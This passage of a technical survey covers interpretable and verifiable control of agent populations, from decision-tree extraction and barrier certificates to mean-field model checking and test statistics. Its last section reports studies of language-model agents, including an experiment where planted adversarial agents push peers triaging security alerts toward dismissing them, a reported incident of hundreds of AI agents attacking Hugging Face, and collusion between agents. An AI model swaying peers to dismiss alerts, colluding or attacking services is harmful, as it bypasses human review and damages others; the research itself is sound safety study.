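One of their test games shows what can go wrong. Two defenders protect two targets from an adversary that doesn't know which target is real. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at once. If one defender's tree always goes to the real target and its partner is a network that covers whichever target is free, the team succeeds and the tree looks good. The second defender's tree can learn the same habit for the same reason. When the two trees play together, both go to the real target, which leaves the other uncovered and reveals to the adversary which one is real.

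The extracted trees fit this explanation. Both of IVIPER's defenders relied mostly on the position of the real target. With trees of depth 4, they succeeded in about 33 per cent of games, averaged over several kinds of adversary. The networks from which the trees were extracted succeeded in 79 to 93 per cent, depending on the adversary.

### Growing the trees together

MAVIPER, the second method in the same paper, instead collects data by running all the trees together, so the data include the situations the trees create for one another. It also grows the trees in turns, one level at a time.

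Before adding a level to one agent's tree, MAVIPER predicts what every agent's finished tree would do, using provisional trees fitted to the same data. In the experiments, it kept a state only if at most one agent was likely to act wrongly there, because one defender's correct move helps little if the others will fail anyway. It also accounts for the other agents' possible actions when weighting each state.

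MAVIPER's defenders usually concentrated on different targets and succeeded in about 77 per cent of games. The method also did better than IVIPER when three agents had to spread out over three targets. In a chase with two predators and two prey, it clearly did better in only some tests. Removing either the prediction step or the new weights made the defenders worse.

But growing trees together is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster method, HYDRAVIPER, which coordinates the agents through the training data. It gives each situation one weight for the whole team, equal to the difference in value between the networks' joint action and the worst joint action. It then trains each agent's tree separately, but on the same sample of situations.

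HYDRAVIPER also saves simulation time by collecting more data in later rounds, when the trees are closer to their final form, and by running most of its tests on the most promising sets of trees.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two games and two simulated traffic corridors, with one agent for each traffic signal. All the trees had a maximum depth of 4. The table gives the average result and, in brackets, the minutes of computing needed to extract the trees. Higher is better for the defenders' reward, and lower is better for the rest.

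| Task | Trees | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading over targets, penalty | 3 | 122.7 | 160.9 (41) | 144.4 (353) | 144.5 (3) |
| Defending targets, reward | 2 | 8.2 | 6.9 (34) | 7.7 (196) | 7.7 (20) |
| Cologne traffic, queue length | 3 | 18.9 | 22.1 (564) | 25.9 (625) | 16.7 (228) |
| Ingolstadt traffic, queue length | 7 | 23.0 | 21.5 (1,262) | 24.3 (872) | 19.8 (187) |

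HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER in the games and did better in traffic, and it always took less time. The differences between the defenders are within the margin of error. In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees controlled traffic better than the networks they were copying, by more than the margin of error. When HYDRAVIPER used a tenth of the simulation runs there, the average queue was 21.9 and extraction took 108 minutes.

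The results also confirm that recordings of the networks are not enough to fit a good tree. Trees fitted only to recordings, without weighting, had average queues of 138 in Cologne and 169 in Ingolstadt.

### Seven agents and two thousand

As far as Chen and colleagues know, the seven junctions in Ingolstadt are the largest coordinated team for which anyone has extracted readable policies. They contrast this with an earlier simulation in which neural networks with shared parameters controlled 2,510 traffic lights.

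HYDRAVIPER finds a team's worst joint action by trying every one. The seven junctions in Ingolstadt have 1,944 joint actions, or about three options per junction. At that rate, 2,510 junctions would have about 10^1,198. Chen and colleagues therefore divide junctions into groups of neighbours. Using two groups in Ingolstadt reduced the largest number of joint actions in either group to 72 and cut the running time by a fifth, without making traffic worse. The method also needs value estimates that take every agent's observations as input, and these become harder to learn as the population grows.

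Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would have to read the resulting trees. A tree of depth 4 can contain 15 tests, so 2,510 trees could contain 37,650.

If all the agents share a policy, a single tree could describe it for a population of any size. None of these experiments extracts such a tree, and VIPER's weights might not be suitable for extracting one. In a population of 10,000 heaters, one heater's wrong action hardly affects the grid, so a state where the grid is near its limit could get a low weight. But the heaters would all run the same tree and make the same mistake together. The weights would have to account for the effect of all the heaters making that mistake, just as the policy gradient for the two roads had to include the population effect.

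### When the learned rule turns out to be simple

A policy that acts on the whole population can be much easier to read. In *Harnessing swarms for directed migration of interacting active particles*, Calascibetta, Giraldi and Bec (2025) simulate about 165 self-propelled particles in a narrow channel. Each particle points up, down, left or right, tends to align with its neighbours, and moves forward if the next space is free. Without outside control, the particles can clog the channel or form bands that move in the wrong direction.

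The controller tries to move the swarm to the right. It can't address individual particles, only give one of three commands to all of them:

- *Horizontal:* every particle pointing up or down turns left or right at random.
- *Vertical:* every particle pointing left or right turns up or down at random.
- *Nothing:* the particles carry on as they are.

In practice, a magnetic field could have this effect on magnetised particles.

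The researchers first wrote a simple rule by hand that commands "vertical" to break up the movement when the particles point left on average, and "horizontal" to reinforce it when they point right. They then trained a neural network that received both components of the average direction. When the particles' tendency to align was either weak or strong, the network learned almost exactly the handwritten rule and performed equally well.

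At intermediate strengths, the network learned a better rule that was just as simple. It still commanded "vertical" when the average particle pointed left, but did nothing when the average particle pointed right. The horizontal command had packed the particles into dense bands that jammed, whereas particles left alone formed looser groups that moved faster.

Because the policy had only two inputs, the researchers could draw all of it as a coloured map and read the rule from it. Giving the network more information, such as how clustered the particles were, didn't change the learned rule or its performance. Calascibetta and colleagues suggest this is because a choice among three commands can carry at most 1.58 bits of information about the swarm. That limits how much information the controller can use at each step, but it doesn't explain why the average direction is the right information, since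 even a yes-or-no decision could depend on the position of every particle. The experiment shows that a simple rule was enough for this task, in which each command affects all particles equally.

*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) uses a language model to assess the population and explicit rules to choose the intervention, so only part of the system is readable. With this kind of division, the rules can list every permitted intervention, which prevents the language model from inventing a new one. If the system records each diagnosis, an auditor can also tell whether a bad outcome came from a wrong diagnosis or a bad rule.

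But the rules depend on an accurate diagnosis. If the language model mistakes a harmless rumour for a dangerous one in 10 per cent of cases, following the rules exactly will still lead to the wrong intervention in those cases. The diagnosis still needs testing against cases where the right answer is known.

### A readable rule from a wrong model

A rule can be easy to read and still do the opposite of what its designers intended. The clearest example here comes from fluid mechanics rather than a multi-agent system. In *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, Kong and Fresca (2026) rotate three cylinders to control the flow around them, aiming to reduce a penalty based on the drag and sideways forces on the cylinders.

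Simulating the flow accurately takes a lot of computation, so Kong and Fresca train a model of it that takes less. They then fit a linear formula to the model's *action gradient*, which is the predicted change in the quantity being minimized when a cylinder turns slightly faster or slower. The formula converts nine measurements into three rotation speeds.

Kong and Fresca's first model predicted the cost almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9996, but its action gradients had a correlation of only 0.459 with those from the accurate simulation. A second model, which received the whole flow field instead of nine measurements, reached 0.938. Only the second model met the acceptance thresholds they had set in advance.

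They fitted a law of the same form to each model and tested both in the accurate simulation, from the same eight starting conditions. The two formulas were equally readable, but the law from the accepted model lowered the cost by 16 per cent, while the law from the rejected model raised it by 18 per cent.

A model can predict well and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the weather changes a building's energy use by a standard deviation of 10 units, and the controller's actions change it by a standard deviation of only 0.1. A model that gets the effect of the weather right but the effect of the controller backwards still predicts energy use with a correlation of 0.9998, yet a controller based on it would always push energy use in the wrong direction.

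Kong and Fresca's check compares the model's gradient with the effect of nudging each action up and down in the accurate simulation. It is valid only near the actions tested. In another of their experiments, a model that passed the check at one fixed action failed it around the actions the finished controller used. The equivalent check for a population would change the shared policy slightly for every agent and compare the predicted and actual effects on the whole group.

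### Measuring fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely an extracted rule matches the policy it came from. The cylinders show that fidelity to a model is worthless if the model is wrong. Even when the original policy is good, each way of measuring fidelity has a blind spot:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Share of states where the rule and the network give the same action | A single disastrous difference, as in the corridor |
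| Difference in reward over test runs | Different behaviour that earns the same score, and rare failures |
| Disagreements weighted by their cost | Errors in the estimated costs |
| Behaviour of the population when every agent runs the rule | Situations that the simulation leaves out |

The toy Pong game illustrates the problem with comparing rewards. The network had a perfect average over 50 games and the extracted tree also played perfectly, but the tree had a flaw that the network didn't share. Fifty games without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network might have had other flaws, which they had no way to find. The proof that the repaired tree never loses doesn't cover the network, so an operator who wants to rely on the proof has to run the tree.

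By contrast, the Ingolstadt trees produced shorter queues than the networks, so they must have acted differently in some situations that affected the queues. They are good replacements for the networks, but this difference makes them questionable as explanations of how the networks behave.

Extraction can also remove randomness that a population needs. Suppose a shared network gives each heater in the first section's 100 cold rooms a 0.52 probability of switching on, so about 52 come on. If each leaf of the extracted tree stores only the most likely action, the tree switches on all 100. The tree matches the network's most likely action in every state, but it nearly doubles the load. If the probability falls to 0.48, the network's load hardly changes, but the tree's load drops from 100 heaters to none. Testing the whole population together would reveal this problem, and storing probabilities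 in the leaves would fix it.

### Whether people understand the rules

Most papers treat small trees as readable. Milani and colleagues limit their trees to a depth of 6, reasoning that a person can work through a small tree from start to finish. Chen and colleagues measure performance and computing cost. Neither paper tests whether people can use the trees to predict what the agents will do.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found shallow trees easier to understand than neural networks. They also cite a study of the card game Hanabi as evidence that people understand and trust learned agents less than simpler ones, even when the learned agents perform better. But trust is weak evidence of understanding, since people can trust a rule they have misread.

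Making a tree small enough to read can lower its performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from networks trained on ten single-agent tasks. On most tasks the tree scored about as well as the network, but on a simulated running robot the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. On a similar task, Bastani and colleagues' tree scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read.

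Ringer and Tokic then shortened the trees step by step. Their most successful method removes the parts the policy uses least, runs the policy again and undoes the change if the reward falls too far. It records every accepted change with its measured effect on performance, so an auditor can review each simplification. For a simulated moon landing, the average score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 206 with 32, although scores varied so much between runs that small differences mean little.

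Removing rarely used parts is risky when they handle emergencies. Ringer and Tokic check the reward after each change because, as they note, some rarely used parts are essential. But if an emergency never occurs in the test runs, deleting the response to it doesn't lower the reward. A safer procedure would add known emergencies to the tests or protect the branches that handle them from deletion.

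Ringer and Tokic also acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of readability. A larger tree with familiar inputs, such as temperature and price, may be easier to follow than a smaller one with obscure inputs. They conclude that judging readability needs controlled studies with human readers. For a population of agents, such a study should ask people to predict what the whole group will do as well as what one agent will do.

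### Readable parts, unreadable whole

Reading each extracted tree may not be enough to predict what the trees will do together, just as reading the thermostats' rules in the first section didn't reveal the surge they would cause together. Each tree in Ingolstadt has at most 16 leaves, but seven trees have up to 16^7 combinations of leaves, or about 268 million.

Even one short rule for the whole population can have effects that readers couldn't predict from its wording. In the swarm, the two rules differ only in whether the controller acts when the particles are already moving the right way, yet the extra command causes a jam at one strength of alignment and helps at another. How often the controller acts also matters. When the particles aligned strongly, frequent commands broke up the bands that the handwritten rule was supposed to reinforce.

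In the two-server example, the feedback policy had agents on server A move with probability 1/6 when A held 60 per cent of all agents, and with a lower probability when the imbalance was smaller. Suppose an extracted tree simplifies this to "if your server has more than half the agents, move with probability 1/6". This rule always moves agents in the right direction, and is exactly right at 60 per cent. But starting from 53 per cent, it moves too many agents, and A's share falls to 44 per cent. The next step brings it back to 53. A's share ends up swinging between about 45 and 55 per cent indefinitely, with 9 per cent of all agents moving at every step.

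The objection is weak when the agents are exchangeable and there are only two states, as in this example. The readable rule then leads directly to a short equation for the whole population, which makes the swings easy to calculate. If the agents differ or have many possible states, a readable rule may still make a simulation or proof easier, but it can't replace them.

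## Proving and testing properties before deployment

In the two-server example, the swings were visible in a short equation for the whole population before anyone ran the rule. Designers can look for such faults systematically by writing down a property the policy must have, then trying to prove it or find a case where it fails. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, while tests need fewer assumptions but cover only a sample of situations.

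### Stating the property

For a population of agents, the main properties worth checking are:

- *Stability.* After a disturbance, the agents return to normal instead of drifting away or swinging ever further.
- *No collisions.* No two agents ever touch.
- *A cap on a share.* For example, server A never has more than 60 per cent of the agents.
- *Performance under changed conditions.* Costs stay below a limit when the weather, the number of agents or the network differs from training.

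Each property has to become a formula before anyone can prove it. For drones and other moving agents, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, write the second one as

‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖ > 2r for all t ≥ 0 and all j ≠ i

Here p_i(t) is the position of agent i at time t, and r is the radius of a circle big enough to contain one agent. The formula must hold at every moment for every pair of agents, and 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. A policy that keeps every drone on the ground would satisfy it, so Zhang and colleagues also require each agent to reach its goal eventually.

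A property that every agent must satisfy gets harder to guarantee as the population grows. If each agent independently has a 99 per cent chance of staying within its limits, the chance that all of them do is 82 per cent for 20 agents but only 0.004 per cent for 1,000. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) notes this effect in a benchmark where each of 20 agents has to stay in the middle half of its range. A cap on the share of agents in a given state gets easier to guarantee as the population grows, because random differences between agents average out.

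### Stable agents in an unstable population

The heat pumps from the linear model show why a stability check has to cover the population as well as its members. Suppose they now share a building, so that each room also gains 0.2 degrees per step for every degree by which the average room is too warm. The law is still a = −K(x − m) − Lm, where x is one room's error and m is the average error. Leaving out the shocks, a room's deviation from the average, y = x − m, and the average itself follow

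y′ = (1 − K) y

m′ = (1.2 − L) m

Deviations die out if K is between 0 and 2, and the average settles if L is between 0.2 and 2.2. With K = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the deviations halve at every step while the average error grows by 10 per cent:

| Step | One room's deviation from the average | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 degree | 1 degree |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 6.7 |

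Two simple checks will miss the whole building overheating. If an engineer warms one room while the others are at their target, that room will recover, and if the engineer compares the rooms, their temperatures will agree closely. The training cost might not reveal the problem either, because discounting keeps the total finite, as it did for the unstable policy with K = −0.1.

In a line of vehicles, each car may recover from a disturbance yet pass a slightly larger one to the car behind. If every car magnifies a change in speed by 5 per cent, the change is more than 11 times as large after 50 cars. *String stability* is the requirement that disturbances do not grow as they spread from agent to agent.

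Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give a condition that guarantees string stability for any number of agents. Each agent has a *Lyapunov function*, V, a score that is zero at the target and rises with distance from it. Apart from outside disturbances, the scores must satisfy

next V_i ≤ sum over j of g_ij × V_j

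where j runs over agent i and its neighbours, and the gains g_ij for each agent add up to less than 1. The largest score in the population then shrinks at every step, however many agents there are.

For the heat pumps, a room's next error is 0.5x + 0.6m. The gains add up to 1.1, so the policy fails the condition, as it should. Raising L to 0.3 lowers the 0.6 to 0.4, and the policy passes. A good policy can also fail. With K = 1.5 and L = 1.2, the gains add up to exactly 1, although both kinds of error die out.

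### Checking a neural network case by case

When the policy or the Lyapunov function is a neural network, nobody can check the condition by hand. A *neural-network verifier* takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It returns either a proof that the claim holds or an input that violates it, unless it runs out of time.

Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Writing such a unit as ReLU, take the small network

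f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and the claim that f(x) is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 2. A verifier could proceed as follows:

1. Bound each unit separately. The first outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so f is between −1 and 2. That is too loose to prove the claim.
2. Split the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on.
3. Check each part. Below 1, the second unit outputs zero and the first outputs less than 1. From 1 upwards, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The claim holds in both parts.

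Each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases to check, so 50 such units could produce about 10^15 cases. Verifiers avoid checking many of these cases separately by finding tighter bounds, but large networks remain difficult to verify.

Zhou and colleagues keep the queries small by checking one agent and its neighbours at a time. They train one network to predict the agent's next state and another to serve as its Lyapunov function. A verifier then looks for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, and the training algorithm uses these counterexamples to correct the networks. For larger systems, they reuse verified functions from smaller or structurally equivalent systems. They report that this makes training and verification efficient under certain practical conditions, in simulations of vehicle platoons, drone formations and microgrids.

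The proof concerns a learned model of the vehicles, so it needs a safety margin for the model's errors. Zhou and colleagues measure the largest error on a grid of test points, then add an allowance for the gaps between them. Suppose that error is 0.01, the diagonal of a grid cell is 0.02, and neither the true nor the learned dynamics can magnify a difference more than twofold. The model is then wrong by at most

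0.01 + ½ × (2 + 2) × 0.02 = 0.05

If V changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, each inequality must hold by a margin of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The engineers have to know from physics how sensitive the true dynamics are. They also need many measurements, since a grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has 10^12 points.

Some properties concern the order of events, such as "after every alarm, some agent eventually responds". *Linear temporal logic* expresses them with operators for "always" and "eventually". *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) shows how to verify such properties for systems of several neural agents that remember past observations. Earlier methods often covered only a single agent, a limited period or agents without memory.

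Designers can also restrict training to policies that are stable by construction. *Distributed Control of Network Systems* (2025) does this with graph neural networks and reports that the policies stayed stable with different numbers of agents in a navigation task. With such policies, designers don't need to verify stability after training, but they still need to check other properties.

### Barrier certificates for many agents

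A *barrier function*, h, is zero or more in situations from which the policy can keep the agents safe, and negative elsewhere. The policy has to satisfy

rate of change of h + α × h ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it can't fall at all.

For two drones that can change speed instantly, the barrier function h could be the gap between them in metres. If α is 1 per second, the drones may close a gap of 0.4 metres at up to 0.4 metres per second, but a gap of 0.1 metres at only 0.1 metres per second, so the gap never reaches zero. Real drones need time to brake, so their barrier function must also depend on speed.

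Zhang and colleagues use the same function, h, for every agent. It depends only on the agent and its neighbours within sensing range, and only a limited number of agents can fit there without touching. A neighbour's influence on h fades to zero at the edge of the range, so h doesn't jump when an agent enters or leaves. They prove that if every agent satisfies the inequality, and if having h ≥ 0 for all agents rules out collisions, then a population of any size that starts with h ≥ 0 for all agents stays in that safe region.

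The theorem requires the inequality to hold in every situation, but training penalises violations only in situations that the simulator produces. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying the trained networks is difficult, if not impossible. The network that GCBF+ trains may therefore not quite be a barrier function, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

Zhang and colleagues trained the networks with 8 agents and tested them with up to 1,024 in a fixed area. With more than 1,000 agents, over 80 per cent avoided every collision. That is far better than the competing methods did on the harder tasks, but nearly 200 agents may still have collided, and none would have if the theorem's conditions had held. In less crowded tests with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, more than 98 per cent reached their goals safely.

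The policy also relies on the other agents running it. Each agent has to predict how its neighbours will move, and during training those neighbours followed the same policy. An agent from another manufacturer might follow a different one. Crowding causes a different failure, in which agents avoid collisions but block one another and never reach their destinations.

In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) try to supply the missing proof. They train a barrier function and a Lyapunov function for each agent, then check both with a neural-network verifier, allowing a margin for errors in the model. To save computation, they reuse functions verified for a small system in a larger one with the same local structure. They test the approach in simulations of robots and vehicle platoons.

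### Model checking through the limiting equations

*Model checking* algorithms decide whether a formula holds in a mathematical model. For a large population, the exact model may have too many states to search. *Fluid Model Checking* (2012) therefore replaces the interacting agents with one agent whose surroundings follow the equations for an infinite population.

Suppose each infected computer in a network is repaired at a rate of once per hour, and each healthy one catches a virus at a rate of 2m per hour, where m is the infected share. The method has four steps:

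1. Write down the rates at which one computer changes state, as above.
2. Turn them into an equation for the population: dm/dt = 2m(1 − m) − m.
3. Solve it. Starting from 10 per cent, m rises towards 50 per cent and never passes it.
4. Check the formulas. "At most 60 per cent of computers are infected" holds throughout. For a single computer, the infection rate never exceeds 1 per hour, so a healthy computer stays healthy for the next hour with probability at least e^(−1), or 37 per cent.

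*Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties* (2015) explains that one agent's behaviour stays random even in an infinite population, although the path of the population as a whole is predictable. The method can study one agent alone because that agent responds only to the average behaviour of the others.

The number of equations depends on how many states an agent has, so the calculation takes no longer for a billion computers than for a thousand. However, it is exact only in the limit of an infinite population. For populations in the hundreds, *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (2017) recommends a correction that adds normally distributed random variation. With 200 computers, this gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points once the infected share has settled around 50 per cent. The share is then above 60 per cent about 2 per cent of the time, so a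 property that holds in the infinite model fails in the real network.

The equation is also inaccurate over long periods. In any finite network, all the infected computers will eventually happen to be repaired before they infect others, and the virus will disappear. The equation, however, predicts that half the computers stay infected forever. The limit theorem covers only a fixed period, and according to *Fluid Model Checking*, the known error bounds depend on the length of that period and are very loose.

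In the continuous-time version, agents change state one at a time. *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking* (Latella and colleagues, 2013) covers agents that all act at each tick of a common clock, like those in the two-server example. Its method builds the model during the check instead of constructing all of it beforehand.

### Learning under a constraint on the distribution

The methods so far mostly check an existing policy. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2023) instead builds a constraint on the population distribution into the learning algorithm. The constraint has to hold at every step, so a safe distribution in the evening can't compensate for an unsafe one at noon.

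The algorithm doesn't know how the agents move and has to learn it from data:

1. It fits ten neural networks to the movements recorded so far. Where their predictions disagree, the model is uncertain.
2. It calculates how far the true distribution could be from the predicted one, and tightens the constraint by a corresponding margin.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest reward under any model that fits the data, subject to the tighter constraint.
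4. It runs the policy for one episode, adds the new data and starts again. The margin shrinks as the model improves.

To enforce the constraint, the algorithm adds the logarithm of the remaining room to the reward. This term is 0 when the room is 1, −2.3 at 0.1 and −6.9 at 0.001. The term falls without limit as the distribution approaches the boundary, so crossing it is never worthwhile.

Jusup and colleagues tested the algorithm on repositioning empty vehicles in a simulation based on trips in Shenzhen, China, in 2016. They divided the area into a 25 × 25 grid of squares, each about 550 metres wide, and three evening hours into 12 steps. The reward increased as the distribution of vehicles more closely matched passenger demand. The constraint kept some vehicles in quieter districts by requiring the *entropy* of the vehicles' distribution, a measure of spread, to be at least 85 per cent of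 its maximum.

A fleet spread evenly over 238 of the 625 squares has about 85 per cent of the maximum entropy. Demand alone had 67 per cent, equivalent to an even spread over about 75 squares. The learned policy met the constraint at every step, while a policy trained without it did not. After about 80 simulated days, the algorithm did as well as one that was given the vehicles' movements from the start. With ten vehicles reporting data instead of one, it took about 15 days.

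Jusup and colleagues also applied the policy to finite fleets. It performed well with 10,000 vehicles, compared with about 17,000 in the real fleet. But it sent some vehicles into water or to places without roads, because the constraint applies to the population as a whole, not to each vehicle. The constraint also doesn't protect any particular district. A fleet spread evenly over 238 squares would satisfy it while leaving the other 387 empty, so a regulator who wants service everywhere should set a minimum for each district.

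The guarantee assumes that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable. Jusup and colleagues note that their neural networks don't ensure this, although they found the estimates accurate enough in the experiments. The formula for the margin can also give a far larger margin than needed. Even if neither the dynamics nor the policy magnifies differences, and the uncertainty is the same everywhere, the formula multiplies that uncertainty by more than a billion at the twelfth step. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

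### From infinitely many agents to N

Suppose a proof shows that exactly half of an infinite population is on server A. With N agents who choose independently, the share will differ a little from one half. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that it differs by more than ε:

probability ≤ 2 × e^(−2Nε²)

The table applies it to a difference of more than 5 percentage points.

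| Agents | Hoeffding's bound | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 121 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 500 | 16 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1.4 per cent | 0.14 per cent |
| 2,000 | 0.009 per cent | 0.0007 per cent |

For 100 agents, the bound on the probability is at least 100 per cent, so it is useless. For 1,000 agents, a designer who needs a cap of 60 per cent can prove a cap of 55 per cent for the infinite population and rely on the 5-point margin.

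The bound applies to a single step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. That sum is 0.9 per cent with 2,000 agents, but 135 per cent with 1,000, which is too high to guarantee anything.

This calculation also takes the expected share at each step as given. If agents respond to the current share, an early random error changes what they do next. The designer then has to add the finite-population error from the earlier sections, which can grow from step to step.

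### Correlated agents and wrong models

Hoeffding's inequality fails if the agents' choices are correlated. Suppose each agent has a 50 per cent chance of choosing A, but any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the share is then

0.5 × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

If each of 1,000 agents takes an action with probability one half, the share that takes it has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points when the agents act independently, but 5.2 when their choices have a pairwise correlation of 0.01. The correlated population varies as much as 91 independent agents would. With the same correlation, a million agents would vary as much as about 100 independent ones, so adding more agents hardly reduces the variation.

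Such correlation can come from a common news report, a shared sensor or, for copies of one language model, the same misreading of a message. Carmona and Laurière point out that common randomness can keep agents correlated even as their number goes to infinity. If the designer can list the possible common shocks, the remedy is to prove the property separately for each one. Given the shock, the agents' remaining random choices may be independent, in which case the inequality applies again.

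An error in the model is worse, because a larger population makes failure more likely. Suppose the proof assumes that each agent chooses A with probability 50 per cent. The calculation for independent agents then puts the chance that the share on A misses 50 per cent by more than five percentage points, in either direction, at no more than 1.4 per cent for 1,000 agents and practically zero for 100,000. If the true probability is 56 per cent, the share exceeds 55 per cent nearly three quarters of the time with 1,000 agents and almost always with 100,000. Only a margin for model error, like the ones that Zhou and Jusup and their colleagues use, or a comparison with real data can guard against this.

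### What test runs can establish

Developers have to rely mainly on testing for teams of language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for verifying an arbitrary team by combining proofs about its parts. Failures such as collusion or confusion over roles arise between agents, so checking each agent alone can't rule them out. According to the survey, the rules for exchanging messages are easier to verify. A designer might prove, for example, that agents can't get stuck waiting for one another or gain permissions nobody gave them.

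Tests can put an upper bound on the failure rate without a model of the agents. If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be 1 per cent, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

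Zhang and colleagues flew six real drones past one another in 32 trials without a collision. If the trials were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 9 per cent.

A simulation of 1,000 agents counts as one run, not 1,000, because all the agents share the same weather and network faults. The limit on the failure rate also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If 285 of 300 successful runs were in mild weather and 15 in freezing weather, the overall failure rate is at most about 1 per cent, but the rate in freezing weather could be 18 per cent. Designers need about 300 successful runs in freezing weather to establish the same 1 per cent limit there.

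Repeated testing can also make the rule unreliable. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a policy, each of which fails in 1 per cent of runs, and releases the first to complete 300 runs without a failure. Each version has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. The team therefore needs to test the chosen version again on a fresh set of runs.

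## Large-population models tested on language-model agents

Most of the populations in the earlier sections were heaters, vehicles and computers that followed rules their designers had written. Nobody specifies how a language model will respond to its peers, so researchers have to check a population model against how the agents actually behave. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, forecast how far a few hostile agents would shift a group, then ran the attack. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, built a mean-field game of the July 2026 incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and fitted the game to the records afterwards.

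### Twelve agents and one alert

Magistrali and Shani had 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, sort security alerts. Each agent can escalate an alert, which keeps it open for human review, or dismiss it. All the agents see the same alert in every round. In the main test, the alert concerns a data transfer to an approved backup company. The records match, including one that arrived late, so either choice is defensible.

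Each round consists of 12 encounters between randomly chosen pairs. The two agents choose without seeing each other's choice, then each adds both choices to a memory of its last five encounters. Under the scoring rules in the prompt, an agent gains 100 points for matching its partner and loses 50 for differing. After 15 rounds, the researchers replace some of the agents with adversaries that always dismiss the alert and give the same expert-sounding reason.

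The adversaries are a *committed minority*, a group that never changes its position. Magistrali and Shani cite earlier experiments, with people and with language models, in which such groups overturned a convention. Whether that happens depends on how sharply the other agents respond to their peers. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of dismissing if at most two of its last five partners dismissed, and a 90 per cent chance if three or more did. Without adversaries, a large population could stay at about 11 per cent dismissals or at about 89 per cent. If adversaries make up a quarter of the population, they push the rest from the low level to the high one, and the rest stay there after the adversaries leave. If agents respond more gradually, the adversaries shift the average only while they are present.

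### From attack-free logs to a forecast

The forecast starts with a *response curve*, g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when its memory contains d dismissals by partners. Magistrali and Shani estimated it from the attack-free rounds of 12 runs. They took the probability of each choice from the model's output probabilities, so every decision provided a probability rather than just a yes or no.

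Suppose there are N agents, of which k are adversaries, and the honest agents dismiss with probability m. An honest agent has N − 1 possible partners, so the probability that a random partner dismisses is

φ = (k + (N − k − 1) m) / (N − 1)

If the five remembered choices are independent, d follows a binomial distribution, and the honest agents' average response is

F(m) = sum over d of [ probability of d dismissals in five ] × g(d)

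The forecast is the value of m for which F(m) = m, because at that rate the agents' choices reproduce the memories that led to them. A mean-field game has to satisfy the same kind of consistency condition, but the agents here respond as they did in the logs instead of optimising.

Magistrali and Shani print the full response curve for a second alert, which matches the main one except that a minor record is still missing. The table shows this curve and how often each kind of memory should occur according to the formulas. All figures are percentages.

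| Dismissals in memory | Probability of dismissing | Share of memories, no adversaries | Share of memories, 6 adversaries among 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8 | 24.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 22.3 | 39.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 34.7 | 8.4 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 49.0 | 1.4 | 40.1 |
| 5 | 66.1 | 0.1 | 25.7 |

Without adversaries, the consistent rate is 24.5 per cent. When six adversaries arrive, the probability that a partner dismisses initially rises to (6 + 5 × 0.245)/11, or 66 per cent. The honest agents then dismiss 41 per cent of the time, which adds more dismissals to their memories. Repeating the calculation raises their rate to 46 per cent, then 47, until it settles at 47.7.

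The published forecast for the end of a 30-round attack on this alert is almost the same, 47.8 per cent, but the measured figure was 59.6. One possible reason, shown in the table, is that two thirds of memories should contain four or five dismissals under attack, but only about 1.5 per cent do without one. The last two points on the curve therefore rest on just 97 and 11 decisions. In Magistrali and Shani's breakdown, most of the error comes from agents responding more strongly to a given number of dismissals than the curve predicts. The cause could be the thin data, or the adversaries' arguments may have persuaded agents in a way that a count of dismissals can't represent.

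### Forecasts and measurements

The method did much better on the main alert. The researchers stored each forecast in the project's archive before running the attack, and then averaged four runs:

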